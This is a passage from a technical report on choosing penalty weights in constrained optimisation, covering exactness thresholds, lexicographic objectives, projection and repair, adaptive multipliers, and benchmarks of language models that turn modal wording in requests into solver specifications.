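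Large weights also leave less numerical precision for the objective. A quantum annealer accepts coefficients only within a fixed range, so an operator who uses a large penalty has to scale down the objective too. Alessandroni and colleagues tested ten small portfolio problems on a trapped-ion quantum computer and found that their smaller weights made the best solution more than ten times as likely to appear.

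A weight just above the exact threshold can still be too low for an approximate solver. If one permitted solution has a total of 4 and a hundred violating ones each have a total of 5, a solver that always finds the minimum returns the permitted solution. A solver that picks each solution with probability proportional to e^(−total) returns it less than 3% of the time, because there are so many violating ones. Adding 9 to the penalty raises that to over 99%.

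In *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers*, Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the penalty weight on Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a special-purpose solver. As they raised the weight, the output switched quite abruptly from mostly violating the constraints to mostly satisfying them, and beyond that point the permitted solutions got worse. The range of good weights also narrowed as the problems grew, and a standard formula would have set the weight several orders of magnitude too high. *A Tutorial on Formulating and Using QUBO Models* (2018) described the range of good weights as a "Goldilocks region" of considerable size, which may be true of small problems but is a risky assumption for large ones.

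### Local and global exactness

Without convexity, a weight that prevents small violations may fail to prevent large ones, because the gain per unit of violation can grow with the violation. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) expresses the local threshold as a limit of the gain per unit of penalised violation at points approaching the solution. *Norm-Cone Conjugation for Nonconvex Optimization* (García-Castaño and Melguizo-Padial, 2026) characterises the global threshold. For a single constraint, this characterisation can be shown on a graph of the best attainable objective against the amount by which the constraint is loosened. A weight is globally exact if a straight line that starts at the curve's value at zero and falls at a rate equal to the weight never rises above the curve. The threshold is the smallest such weight.

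A short problem shows how far apart the two thresholds can be:

minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5

The cosine falls as x grows, so the solution is the largest permitted x, π/6, where the objective is 0.866 and the multiplier is 0.577. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) use this type of problem in *Position* to criticise a different penalty, described below. The calculation that follows is original to this report.

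The penalty adds μ to the objective for each unit by which sin x exceeds 0.5. If μ is greater than 0.577, the total rises just above π/6, so π/6 is a local minimum. But the curve bends downward beyond π/6, and the total eventually falls again. At the far end, x = π/2, the objective is 0 and the violation is 0.5, so the total is 0.5μ. That is below the total of 0.866 at π/6 until μ reaches 1.732, three times the multiplier of 0.577.

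At μ = 1, the total is 0.866 at the permitted solution, π/6, and 0.5 at the violating end, π/2. Between them, it peaks at 0.914 at π/4. A search that starts at x = 0.2 and moves downhill in small steps therefore stops at π/6, while one that compares totals across the whole interval returns π/2.

Random restarts show what happens in between. Suppose a local search starts at a random point of the interval, and a more thorough optimiser runs ten such searches and keeps the lowest total:

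| Weight | Total at π/6 | Total at π/2 | One search violates | Best of ten violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.866 | 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.866 | 0.75 | 37% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.866 | 1 | 30% | under 0.001% |

More searching makes a violation more likely when the weight is between the two thresholds, and less likely when it is above the global threshold. A test with a weak optimiser can't distinguish the two cases well, because a single search violates the constraint 37% of the time at a weight of 1.5, where the specification leaks, and 30% of the time at a weight of 2, where it doesn't.

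The specification still leaks at a weight of 1.155, even though that is twice the multiplier. The gap between the local and global thresholds grows as the limit becomes stricter. For sin x ≤ 0.1, the local threshold is 0.10 and the global one is 1.11, eleven times as high.

No weight removes the trap at π/2 altogether. The total slopes down towards that point however large μ is, because the sine is flat there while the cosine is still falling. At a weight of 100, about 0.6% of single searches still end at π/2. Dolgopolik treats local minima that violate the constraint as a separate problem of practical importance, since even a globally exact penalty can have them.

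A global threshold may also not exist, as in the earlier problem of minimising −5x² subject to x = 1. *A Unified Approach to the Global Exactness of Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian* (2017) describes a *localisation principle* for deriving global exactness from local exactness at the best solutions. The principle requires an extra condition, which excludes problems whose penalised solutions diverge to infinity. The solutions can't diverge on a bounded interval such as [0, π/2], and a finite weight exists.

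### Adding the constraint function itself

Machine-learning code often adds the constrained quantity to the objective, without subtracting the limit and without the max that makes the penalty zero below it. For the cosine problem, the total is then

cos x + c·sin x

instead of cos x + μ·max(0, sin x − 0.5). The two lines look alike in a program, but Ramirez and colleagues prove that no coefficient c makes the first one return π/6. The curve bends downward over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. The total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the optimiser goes to π/2 and ignores the limit. If c is above 1, it goes to 0 and gives up far more of the objective than the limit requires. At c = 1 the ends tie.

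The formula also omits the limit of 0.5. Writing c·(sin x − 0.5) wouldn't fix this, because it changes the total by the same amount for every x and so leaves the optimum where it was. The coefficient c sets the rate of exchange between the two quantities, and the resulting level of sin x depends on the shape of the problem. The term also keeps rewarding the optimiser for lowering sin x after the limit is met, which a penalty on the violation would not do. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such penalties from their criticism.

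In convex problems, a weighted constraint function can work, but only with the right coefficient. In the running example, the coefficient plays the same role as the price per unit when the limit could be traded. Only a coefficient of 4 gives x = 1, whereas a penalty on the violation also works at any higher weight.

Discrete problems show the same pattern. Kužel and colleagues consider adding a fixed reward for each selected point, with no penalty for missing the target of k. The reward works if it is larger than the largest decrease in the original objective per point from selecting fewer than k, and smaller than the smallest increase per point from selecting more. When no number lies between the two, a linear reward can't enforce the count, and the specification needs a squared penalty as well.

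Ramirez and colleagues also measured how hard it is to find a suitable coefficient. They trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 coefficients up to 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the next one, 2.15, raised it to 75% but reduced accuracy to 74%. They also tried a method that updates a multiplier during training, using the same 20 values as step sizes. With 15 of them, it reached 70% with an accuracy of 84%. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the coefficients they had tried, and they acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that worked. In another experiment, which required a network to use at most half of its connections, they needed seven complete training runs to find an acceptable coefficient.

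The same paper solves the cosine problem with damped multiplier updates, which are equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. The runs reached the correct solution at every limit tested, but all started from x = 0.5, so they show that the method works locally. Local and global thresholds differ for this method too. With a limit of 0.5 and the correct multiplier, a squared term makes π/6 a local minimum once ρ exceeds 1.54, but the total at π/2 stays lower until ρ reaches 4.62.

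### When no multiplier exists

No finite weight was enough for the two curved regions that touched only at the origin. The same failure can occur in a convex problem with a single variable:

minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0

Only x = 0 satisfies the constraint, so it is the solution. A multiplier would have to make the slope of x + λx² zero at that point, but the slope there is 1 whatever λ is. With an absolute-value penalty on the violation, the optimiser minimises x + μx² and returns

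x = −1/(2μ)

A weight of 10 gives −0.05 and a weight of 1000 gives −0.0005. The estimate that uses a point satisfying the constraint with some margin also fails, because x² ≤ 0 has no such point.

Burke proves that a finite weight makes the solution a local minimum of the penalised problem if and only if the problem is *calm* there. A problem is calm at its solution if, for points nearby, loosening the constraint by u never improves the objective by more than some fixed multiple of u. In the example, loosening the constraint to x² ≤ u lets x fall to −√u, a gain of 1/√u per unit of loosening. That ratio is 100 for u = 0.0001 and 1000 for u = 0.000001, and it grows without limit as u shrinks, so the problem is not calm.

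As with the squared version of x ≤ 1, the problem is how the formula expresses the requirement. The constraint x = 0 permits the same point and has a multiplier of size 1, so any weight above 1 enforces it. A small tolerance also helps. With x² ≤ 0.0001, the solution is −0.01 and the multiplier is 50.

Burke cites a result by Frank Clarke that, under mild conditions, almost every small shift of the limits produces a calm problem. Missing multipliers would therefore be rare if people chose limits at random, but zero is a natural choice. Someone who wants several quantities to match their targets may well add up the squared errors and require the total to be zero, which recreates the example in more dimensions.

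Raising the weight tenfold helps to identify the problem, because x then moves ten times closer to zero but doesn't reach it. Multiplier estimates are harder to interpret. Ramirez and colleagues note that an estimate which never stops growing often means the constraint is impossible to satisfy, but in this example the estimate grows forever even though the constraint is satisfiable. If the estimate starts at 1 and increases by the violation in each round, it is only about 9 after a thousand rounds, and x is still −0.055. The violation distinguishes the two cases, because it shrinks towards zero here but would level off at a positive amount if the constraint were impossible.

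## Keeping a requirement out of the trade-off

A penalty needs a weight because it puts the requirement and the objective into the same sum. If the requirement stays out of the sum, nobody has to find a weight. A solver can enforce the requirement as a hard constraint, or minimise violations before it optimises the objective. A program can also construct only compliant answers, or keep increasing the penalty for a violation until the violation stops. These methods guarantee different things and behave differently when no solution can meet every requirement.

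### When hard constraints conflict

Hard constraints allow no violation at any saving but, as with Google's overloaded van, they may leave no plan at all. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis*, part of the solver's manual, gives a small example:

minimise x + y subject to x = y, 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and y ≥ 3, where x is a whole number

These constraints contradict each other, so the solver reports that the model is infeasible and returns no plan. To find the cause, Gurobi suggests computing an *irreducible inconsistent subsystem*, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but can if any one of them is removed. Here the set is x = y, x ≤ 2 and y ≥ 3. A large model may contain several such sets, the solver doesn't necessarily find the smallest, and the search can be slow when variables have to be whole numbers. The cause may also be an oversight, such as forgetting that Gurobi gives every variable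 a lower limit of zero by default, which makes some models infeasible when a quantity should be able to go negative.

The solver can also relax the model. It finds the smallest violation that makes a solution possible, then minimises the original objective among the solutions with that violation. The result depends on how the user measures violation:

| Measure | Smallest value | Best x and y | What gives way |
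|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the violations | 1 | 2 and 2 | y is 1 too low |
| Sum of their squares | 0.5 | 2 and 2.5 | y is 0.5 too low and differs from x by 0.5 |
| Number of broken constraints | 1 | 1 and 1 | y is 2 too low |

Asking for as few broken rules as possible can do the most damage, because the solver may break one rule badly. Once it has broken y ≥ 3, breaking it further adds nothing to the count of broken rules, so the objective pulls y down to 1.

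Infeasibility is inconvenient, but it reveals that the demands contradict each other. With a fixed penalty, the solver would produce a plan from the same demands, and nobody would notice the conflict unless they checked the violations.

### Violations first, cost second

For requirements that may have to give way, the same two steps can be part of the model from the start. Let V(x) be the total violation and f(x) the cost:

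1. Find v*, the smallest V(x) that the hard constraints allow.
2. Minimise f(x) subject to the hard constraints and V(x) ≤ v*.

This is a *lexicographic* problem. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that share a first letter. In a lexicographic order, no gain on a lower-ranked goal can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one.

Gurobi's documentation illustrates the pattern with a planner who has 10 units in stock. Customer A wants 8, at a shipping cost of 2 each, and customer B wants 5, at a cost of 1 each. A slack variable for each customer measures the shortfall. The first step minimises the total shortfall, which is 3 because total demand is 13. The second step finds the cheapest plan with that shortfall, which is to send 5 units to each customer at a cost of 15.

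Sending A one unit fewer would save 2 but raise the shortfall to 4, and the second step excludes such plans. It would still exclude them if each unit for A cost 2 million to ship. If we instead minimise a weighted sum of shortfall and cost, the plan depends on the weight given to the shortfall. With a weight below 1, the best plan is to ship nothing, and with a weight between 1 and 2, it is to supply only B. The result matches the two-step plan once the weight exceeds 2, but if shipping to A cost 2 million per unit, the weight would have to exceed 2 million.

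Customer A still bears the whole shortfall because A is more expensive to supply. This is a leak if A is a hospital and B is a gift shop. Adding another priority level fixes it. If the solver minimises A's shortfall first, then B's, then cost, A receives 8 units and B receives 2, at a cost of 18.

For linear problems, a single weight can reproduce the lexicographic solution. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives a sufficient weight for problems with whole-number coefficients:

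N = 3 × Δ × C

Here C is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective, and Δ is the largest absolute determinant of any square block of the constraint matrix. In the shipping example Δ is 1 and C is 2 + 1 = 3, so N is 9. This is above the true threshold of 2, but it is safe for any stock level and any demand, unlike earlier formulas of this kind. It isn't safe if shipping costs rise, because they are part of C. With more levels of priority, the weights become powers of N. If N is 1,000, three levels need a top weight of a million and four need a billion. Gurobi's *Multiple Objectives* advises against weights above a million because they can cause numerical difficulties. Solving one level at a time avoids these large weights but requires an extra solve for each level.

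Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that there may be no equivalent weight outside special cases such as linear problems. For example, in the earlier problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0, every finite weight left x slightly below zero, but a solver that minimises x² first can only choose x = 0.

Halder and colleagues plan the movements of self-driving cars, whose rules often conflict. When a broken-down vehicle blocks the road, for example, a car can't both stay in its lane and make progress. Writing every exception in advance is often intractable, and weights that suit one scene may not suit the next, so the researchers rank the rules instead. When collision avoidance ranks first, the best of five candidate paths goes round the vehicle and returns to the lane. Their solver rounds each violation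 to one of a limited number of levels and combines the levels into a single number. In decimal, a 3 on the higher goal and a 7 on the lower one would make 37, and no change in the second digit can outweigh a change in the first. The rounding makes a single objective possible, but violations rounded to the same level count as equal.

In practice, the order is not quite absolute. When a model has whole-number variables, Gurobi lets later steps worsen earlier results by up to the tolerance the user has set. Suppose the first step proves that the minimum shortfall is 100, and the relative gap is set to 5%. The second step may then accept a shortfall of up to 105 if that lowers the cost, but no higher, however large the saving.

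A user can also widen that tolerance on purpose, because a strict order is often too rigid. If the last unit for customer A cost a million to deliver, the second step would still have to include it in the plan. Few people would want this for a mild preference, such as a nurse's dislike of night shifts. A soft constraint with a penalty suits such a preference better, because the nurse would give it up for a large enough benefit.

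### Answers that comply by construction

*Projection* moves any point outside the feasible set to the nearest point inside it. Suppose the problem is to minimise (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 goes from x = 0.8 to x = 1.24, and projection brings it back to 1. The next step goes to 1.4 and projection returns it to 1, so the search has settled on the solution. *Reparameterisation* replaces x with an expression that cannot exceed the limit, such as 1 − t². The search can then try any value of t, and the best is t = 0.

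Ramirez and colleagues recommend such methods when the structure of the feasible set lets them run with little computation. For a single limit, projection takes one comparison, but with many curved constraints, finding the nearest permitted point is itself a difficult optimisation problem.

Projecting only the finished answer can give a much worse result than projecting throughout the search. Suppose the objective to minimise is (x − 3)² + 10(y − x)², still with x ≤ 1. Without the limit, the best point is x = y = 3. Projecting that point gives x = 1 and y = 3, with an objective of 44. A search that projects after every small step can adjust y as well, and it reaches x = y = 1, which also satisfies the limit but has an objective of 4.

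*Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that corrects a language model's answers to seven types of routing, scheduling and network problems. The model writes a solution as text, while a grammar blocks any output in the wrong format. A hand-written program for that type of problem then repairs the solution. For deliveries by vans of limited capacity, the program removes repeated stops, inserts missing customers where they add the least distance, and splits overloaded routes. FALCON repeats this process for 8 to 64 candidates and returns the best.

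All of its answers were feasible on 100 test problems of each type. Without the repair step, only 85% were feasible for deliveries and 94% for the travelling salesman problem, in which a single tour has to visit every city. Delivery routes were only slightly longer with repair, averaging 3.52% above the reference solutions, compared with 3.41% without it.

Sampling more answers is not a reliable substitute. An earlier system, LLMCoSolver, had to select as many points of a network as possible, with no two linked. A single attempt gave a feasible answer on 83% of the networks, and at least one of eight attempts did so on 94%. If each attempt had an independent 83% chance of being feasible, all eight would fail on about one network in 1.4 million, but they failed on six of the 100 tested. The failures must have clustered on particular networks, where further attempts help much less.

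Liu and colleagues also state the 100% feasibility as a theorem, but it is a narrow one. They define a repair as a procedure whose output always satisfies the problem's constraints, so feasibility follows from the definition. The guarantee therefore depends on whether each hand-written program meets that definition, and the delivery program, as printed, does not seem to. It applies the travelling-salesman repair to each route separately, and that repair inserts every missing stop, so the program, read literally, sends every van to every customer. A comment beside the step suggests that it should only remove repeats within a route. Even then, a customer could remain on two routes, which the formal problem forbids, because no later step removes the duplicate. The code used in the experiments may handle this case, but the written verification covers only missing customers and overloaded routes.

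Even a correct repair guarantees only the constraints in the formal problem, which here doesn't limit the number of vans. A firm with three vans could receive a plan with four routes, and FALCON would count it as feasible. Adding the limit would require a new repair program, and there may be no fast one, because deciding whether a set of parcels fits into three vans is NP-hard. The seven problem types avoid this difficulty because each has an obvious feasible answer, which for deliveries is to give every customer a separate route.

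### Multipliers that rise with the violation

Neural networks rarely allow a cheap projection or repair. For large ones, Ramirez and colleagues recommend starting with a multiplier that adjusts itself during training. They demonstrate it on the classifier described earlier, whose average predicted probability for one class, p, must be at least 70%. After each training step, the multiplier λ changes by this rule:

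new λ = max(0, λ + η(0.7 − p))

The multiplier rises while p is below the target and falls once p exceeds it. The *dual step size* η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The augmented Lagrangian method updates its multiplier in a similar way, but it solves a whole optimisation problem before each update.

The data were 400 points in two dimensions, half of them in each class. Without the constraint, a linear classifier was right on 99.75% of the points and p was about 50%. Meeting the target therefore had to cost accuracy. Each run trained for 10,000 steps. Seven of the 20 values, used first as a fixed coefficient on p and then as a dual step size, show the pattern:

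| Value | p with fixed coefficient | Accuracy | p with dual step size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 50.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.00215 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

Every coefficient missed the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes came within one percentage point of it. Five of those 15 runs ended below 70%, by at most 0.07 points, so the method reaches the limit but does not strictly guarantee it.

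The other five step sizes, one of which was zero, were too small. The shortfall starts at 0.2, so a step size of 0.0001 adds about 0.00002 to the multiplier at each step and brings it to only 0.2 by the end of training. The successful runs all finished with a multiplier between 1.83 and 1.86. The step size determines how quickly the multiplier reaches that range, whereas a fixed coefficient has to be set correctly before training starts.

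A finer sweep might still find a coefficient that works, probably near 1.83. The sweep also tests only coefficients on p itself. Under the conditions of the exactness theorem, a penalty on the shortfall below 70% should have a local minimum at the target for any weight above about 1.83, and six of the 20 values in the sweep are that large. The experiment therefore shows that an adaptive multiplier is much easier to tune than a fixed coefficient on the constrained quantity, at least on this small problem, but it is not evidence against penalties on the shortfall.

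The extra computation was only about 5% on this task and under 2% on a larger network. A fixed penalty is still simpler to train with, because it needs only one sum and standard tools. Multipliers can oscillate, and when each training step uses a small random batch of data, they are updated from a noisy estimate of the violation. In the cosine problem, the method failed without damping, and damping adds another setting to tune.

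A limit that holds on the training data may also fail on new data, so an average of 70% over these 400 points doesn't ensure 70% over the next 400. This weakens the case for the extra machinery, but Ramirez and colleagues reply that a penalty need not generalise any better. They also argue that a stated limit makes people accountable, because lowering the target from 70% to 65% openly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty's coefficient has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning.

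### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | What it guarantees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that breaks the condition is useless, and a solver can handle it | Hard constraint | Every plan returned satisfies the written constraint, within numerical tolerance | No plan if the constraints conflict |
| Requirements may conflict, and their order of importance is clear | Violations first, cost second | The smallest possible violation, within the solver's tolerance | Accepts any cost to reduce a violation slightly |
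| A cheap way to make any answer comply is available | Projection, reparameterisation or repair | Every answer satisfies the constraints that the procedure covers | A new constraint needs a new procedure, and late repairs can be costly |
| A large neural network has to meet a fixed limit | Adaptive multiplier | No strict guarantee, but usually ends close to the limit if training converges | Can oscillate, and the limit may not hold on new data |
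| The condition is a preference that a large enough benefit should override | Penalty on the violation | A stated price for each unit of violation | The optimiser breaks the condition whenever the gain exceeds the price |

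## Having a language model separate requirements from preferences

Before a solver can run, someone has to decide which conditions are hard, how the soft ones rank and, if the solver will trade them off, how heavily to penalise each violation. A written request seldom settles all of this. It contains words such as "must", "should" and "would like", which linguists call *modal* expressions. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) describes them as a way to calibrate what is required, recommended, expected or simply permitted.

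Suppose a customer writes that a parcel must stay cold, should arrive by Friday and would ideally come in the morning. Based on that wording, a language model can make the temperature a hard constraint and put Friday in a higher priority tier than the morning. If the specification uses penalties instead of tiers, the model also has to choose two penalty values that the customer didn't give.

### Why the wording cannot set the weight

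Another customer "strongly prefers" Friday, and the language model sets a penalty of 10 for each day the parcel is late. Holding the parcel until Saturday would fill a half-empty van and save the firm 8. The penalty exceeds the saving, so the solver delivers on Friday. A month later, the request and the code are unchanged, but higher fuel costs have raised the saving to 12. The solver delivers on Saturday, which lowers the total by 2.

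Any weight above the saving from a delay keeps the delivery on Friday, but that saving depends on the vans, the fuel price and the other orders, which the customer doesn't mention and probably doesn't know. "Strongly prefers" roughly indicates how much a delay matters to the customer, but not how much it would save the firm.

Whether the Saturday delivery is a leak depends on what the customer needs, as with Google's early delivery. If the parcel had to arrive by Friday, even a penalty of 50 would not guarantee it, because the optimiser would still choose a later delivery if that saved more than 50.

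A model given the costs might set better penalty weights, because any weight larger than the most a late plan could save is sufficient. But in one example that Goel and colleagues print in full, the model writes the formulation first, and a program fills in the unit costs afterwards. The model used priority tiers, which need no weights. If it had used penalties, it would have had to guess the weights without the costs.

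A weight can also look large enough to secure a preference when a hard constraint is responsible for the result. In another of their examples, a manager wants to minimise the hours of a nurse, Alice, whose contract guarantees at least 16 hours a week in 8-hour shifts. She strongly prefers to work Monday and Tuesday, and slightly prefers to work Thursday. With penalties of 3 and 1 for each unmet request, the solver gives her Monday and Tuesday, because the contract requires two shifts and those days carry the larger penalties. It drops Thursday because eight more hours would avoid a penalty of only 1.

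The strong preferences seem to have held, but a weight of 3 doesn't offset an 8-hour shift either. Alice works on Monday and Tuesday because her contract requires two shifts, and the weights only determine which days. Without the contract, the solver would give her no shifts, for a total of 7 instead of 17. A lexicographic model that ranks both levels of preference above hours gives her all three days with or without the contract.

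### How models read "must" and "should"

Sorting requirements from preferences by modal words assumes that a model distinguishes between those words. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) added such words to everyday sentences that carried no real duty and asked models whether the result expressed an obligation. On average, the models classified 86% of sentences with "must" as obligations, 83% with "ought", 79% with "should" and 64% with "have to". They barely separated "must" from "should", and they treated "have to" as the weakest of the four, although it is normally as strict as "must".

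People react to modal words too, but less sharply than the models do. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is a clear obligation, adding a modal word raised people's average rating of the everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rating rose from 0.10 to 4.90. This is weak evidence about specifications, because the models date from 2024 and a yes-or-no question about obligation doesn't require ranking "should" below "must". A model might well rank them correctly when the task calls for it.

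### The SoftOR benchmark

SoftOR, which Goel and colleagues built to test their ASTOR system, does call for it. It has 355 problems in four groups:

| Group | Problems | Decision | How the text signals priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS | 85 | Pick one of several supplied plans | "Required", or "preferred" and equally important |
| TravelPlanner | 180 | Combine transport, hotels and restaurants | Modal words in three tiers |
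| LexiBench | 75 | Pick an option, assemble a bundle or allocate quantities | Modal words and explicit comparisons |
| Nurse Rostering | 15 | Assign nurses to shifts | Phrases such as "strongly prefers" |

For the trips, "must", "need" and "cannot" mark a hard constraint, "should", "important" and "plan to" mark a strong preference, and "prefer", "hope" and "would like" mark a weak one. The rules follow a distinction in linguistics between what has to hold, what the speaker intends and what the speaker wants. Some of the classifications are debatable. "Plan to" marks a strong preference but "do not plan" marks a hard constraint, and a traveller who plans to stay in a private room may mean it firmly. An answer therefore counts as correct if it follows this convention, which ASTOR's prompt mentions only as "modal words of varied strength".

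Goel and colleagues wrote LexiBench to test harder rankings. In some of its problems, one important preference conflicts with several minor ones. Others have four or five levels of priority, or give only pairwise comparisons from which the model has to infer the full order.

A program found the correct answers for the trips by listing every valid combination, comparing the violations tier by tier and breaking ties by cost. For COMPASS, it counted how many wishes each supplied plan met. The LexiBench answers came from a similar enumeration or from solving one priority level at a time, and the rosters already had published optima. An answer counts as correct if it matches the best result at every level and in any tie-break, even if the plan is different.

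The six methods used Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on every problem except the rosters, which needed Gemini 3.8 Flash and a larger thinking budget. Direct has the model answer without a solver. Codegen has it write a Gurobi program, and Chain-of-Thought has it write a mathematical model as well. ORThought adds up to three rounds of debugging, and Chain-of-Experts divides the work among several specialised prompts. ASTOR has the model write the structured tree described earlier.

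| Method | Model requests | COMPASS | TravelPlanner | LexiBench | Rosters | All 355 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTOR | 1 | 98.8% | 85.0% | 92.0% | 8 of 15 | 88.5% |
| Chain-of-Experts | 7 | 98.8% | 79.4% | 89.3% | 7 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Codegen | 1 | 98.8% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 9 of 15 | 83.7% |
| Chain-of-Thought | 1 | 95.3% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 9 of 15 | 81.4% |
| ORThought | 1 to 4 | 96.5% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 8 of 15 | 80.0% |
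| Direct | 1 | 56.5% | 75.0% | 5.3% | 0 of 15 | 52.7% |

ASTOR solved 13 more problems than Chain-of-Experts, and ten of those 13 are trip problems. Its lead also depends on the model. On a sample of 45 problems, ASTOR solved 33 with GPT-5, two more than the next best methods. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it tied for first place. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which didn't use reasoning, it solved 12 while Codegen solved 20.

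The benchmark gives more help than a real customer would. For the trips and LexiBench, the instructions for every method stated that no gain on a lesser preference can make up for a loss on a greater one. The models had to work out the order of the preferences, but not that the order was strict.

Preferences also cause most of the difficulty in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026), where models write programs with hard conditions and weighted soft ones for an exact solver. GPT-5.5, planning before it wrote the code, got 92% of the scheduling problems right when they had no user preferences. With three sets of preferences, it got 92%, 20% and 20%. These scores don't separate bad weights from other coding errors, but because the solver was exact, its answers could only be as correct as the preferences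 the model had encoded.

### Rosters with and without the weights

The nurse-rostering problems isolate the effect of the weights better, because Goel and colleagues ran them twice. In the main run, they replaced the published weights of 1, 2, 3 and 100 with phrases, so the models chose their own numbers if they used any. The finished rosters were then scored with the published weights. In the second run, a program inserted the published weights into the models' code before solving. For Direct, which writes no code, the prompt included the weights.

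| Method | Own weights: optimal | Valid but worse | Failed | Weights supplied: optimal | Valid but worse | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codegen | 9 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain-of-Thought | 9 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| ORThought | 8 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Chain-of-Experts | 7 | 8 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| ASTOR | 8 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Direct | 0 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

When the five methods that use a solver chose their own weights, they produced 32 rosters that obeyed every hard rule but missed the optimum by 1 to 6 points. No method reached the optimum on six of the fifteen problems. Once the weights were supplied, every roster that didn't fail outright was optimal, so the missing weights were evidently the obstacle.

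As with the two possible weights for "far more serious", a model can rank the phrases correctly and still give them different relative weights. If it sets weights of 1, 5 and 10 for the three strengths of preference, the solver will break four "slightly prefers" requests to save one "prefers" request. Under the published weights, breaking those four requests carries a penalty of 4, while breaking the one "prefers" request carries a penalty of 2.

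Many sets of weights fit the text, and the score measures how close a guess came to one of them. Goel and colleagues point out that 3, 14, 86 and 1592 would express the same order as the published weights. Describing understaffing as "far more serious" than overstaffing also doesn't settle how a surplus nurse compares with a broken shift request. It would therefore be harsh to call a guess a misreading because it differs from the published weights.

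The five methods that use a solver failed outright ten times in total, up from two, either by producing a roster that broke a hard rule or by producing no roster. Eight of the ten failures occurred on two problems. Supplying the weights doesn't help a model translate the scheduling rules. Some of the increase may be chance, since each method tried each problem only once.

### When cost outweighs a preference

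ASTOR got 41 of the 355 problems wrong. Only one was a technical failure. In the other 40, it returned a wrong answer that could easily pass for a right one. The six LexiBench errors are the most relevant to leaks. In five of them, the model added the preference penalties to the cost, so the solver gave up preferences to save money.

One request, for a laptop, listed five equally important wishes and added that "the cheaper one wins", which made price a tie-break. ASTOR kept all five wishes but put them in the same sum as the price, and the solver chose a laptop that met three of them although another met four. Suppose, for example, that each missed wish adds 100 to the total. A laptop at 900 that meets four wishes then has a total of 1,000, and one at 780 that meets three has a total of 980. In this example, a weight above 120 per missed wish would have prevented the error. A lexicographic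 objective would also have prevented it. ASTOR's grammar supports one, and the instructions had explicitly put price last.

As with an underpriced violation, the penalties in these errors were too small to outweigh the savings, but here they were attached to ranked preferences. ASTOR's answers satisfied every hard constraint in all 75 LexiBench problems. SoftOR measures how accurately a method formulates a problem at one set of costs, and nobody raised the savings to see when more preferences would fail. A formulation that wrongly adds cost and preferences together still passes if its weights are large enough for the prices in that problem, so there may be more than five such formulations.

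Codegen made eight errors on LexiBench, two more than ASTOR, but most were milder. In five of them, it met the right preferences but didn't pick the cheapest answer. Someone who cares more about the preferences than the price would be better off with Codegen on these problems. On the trips, ASTOR did better, meeting 93% of preferences on average compared with Codegen's 85%.

Ordinary phrasing also caused trouble. One request for a service vehicle ranked its wishes by saying "we would sooner run without X than without Y", and ASTOR reversed the order. A request about a makerspace called its top wish "the one thing we will not trade", and ASTOR turned it into a hard constraint. Goel and colleagues count that as a mistake, though many people would read it the same way. Treating the wish as a hard constraint changes the result only when the wish can't be met, because every plan is then ruled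 out instead of the wish being dropped.

On these trips, ASTOR treated 17 of 124 preferences as hard constraints, which did no harm in 11 cases. It also treated 5 of 116 hard constraints as preferences, which allowed the solver to break them, but none of these mistakes caused a failure. That is weak evidence that such mistakes are safe, because the solver will still meet a softened requirement when nothing in the problem makes breaking it worthwhile, and five trips can't show what would happen at other prices.

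A plan can be scored as correct and still be poor. In one LexiBench problem, a manager has 29 crew-days for restoring a habitat. The top preference is to spend at least 21 days on erosion control and wetland repair together. Lesser preferences are to use all 29 days and to spend at least ten on native planting and ten on trails. Meeting the top preference leaves at most eight days for planting and trails, so neither can get ten. ASTOR's answer puts 26 days into wetland repair and one into each of the other three tasks. This counts as correct because ASTOR's lexicographic mode counts unmet preferences but ignores how far each falls short. A plan with seven days of planting would have scored the same, and the manager would surely have preferred it.

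### Importance weights that are not prices

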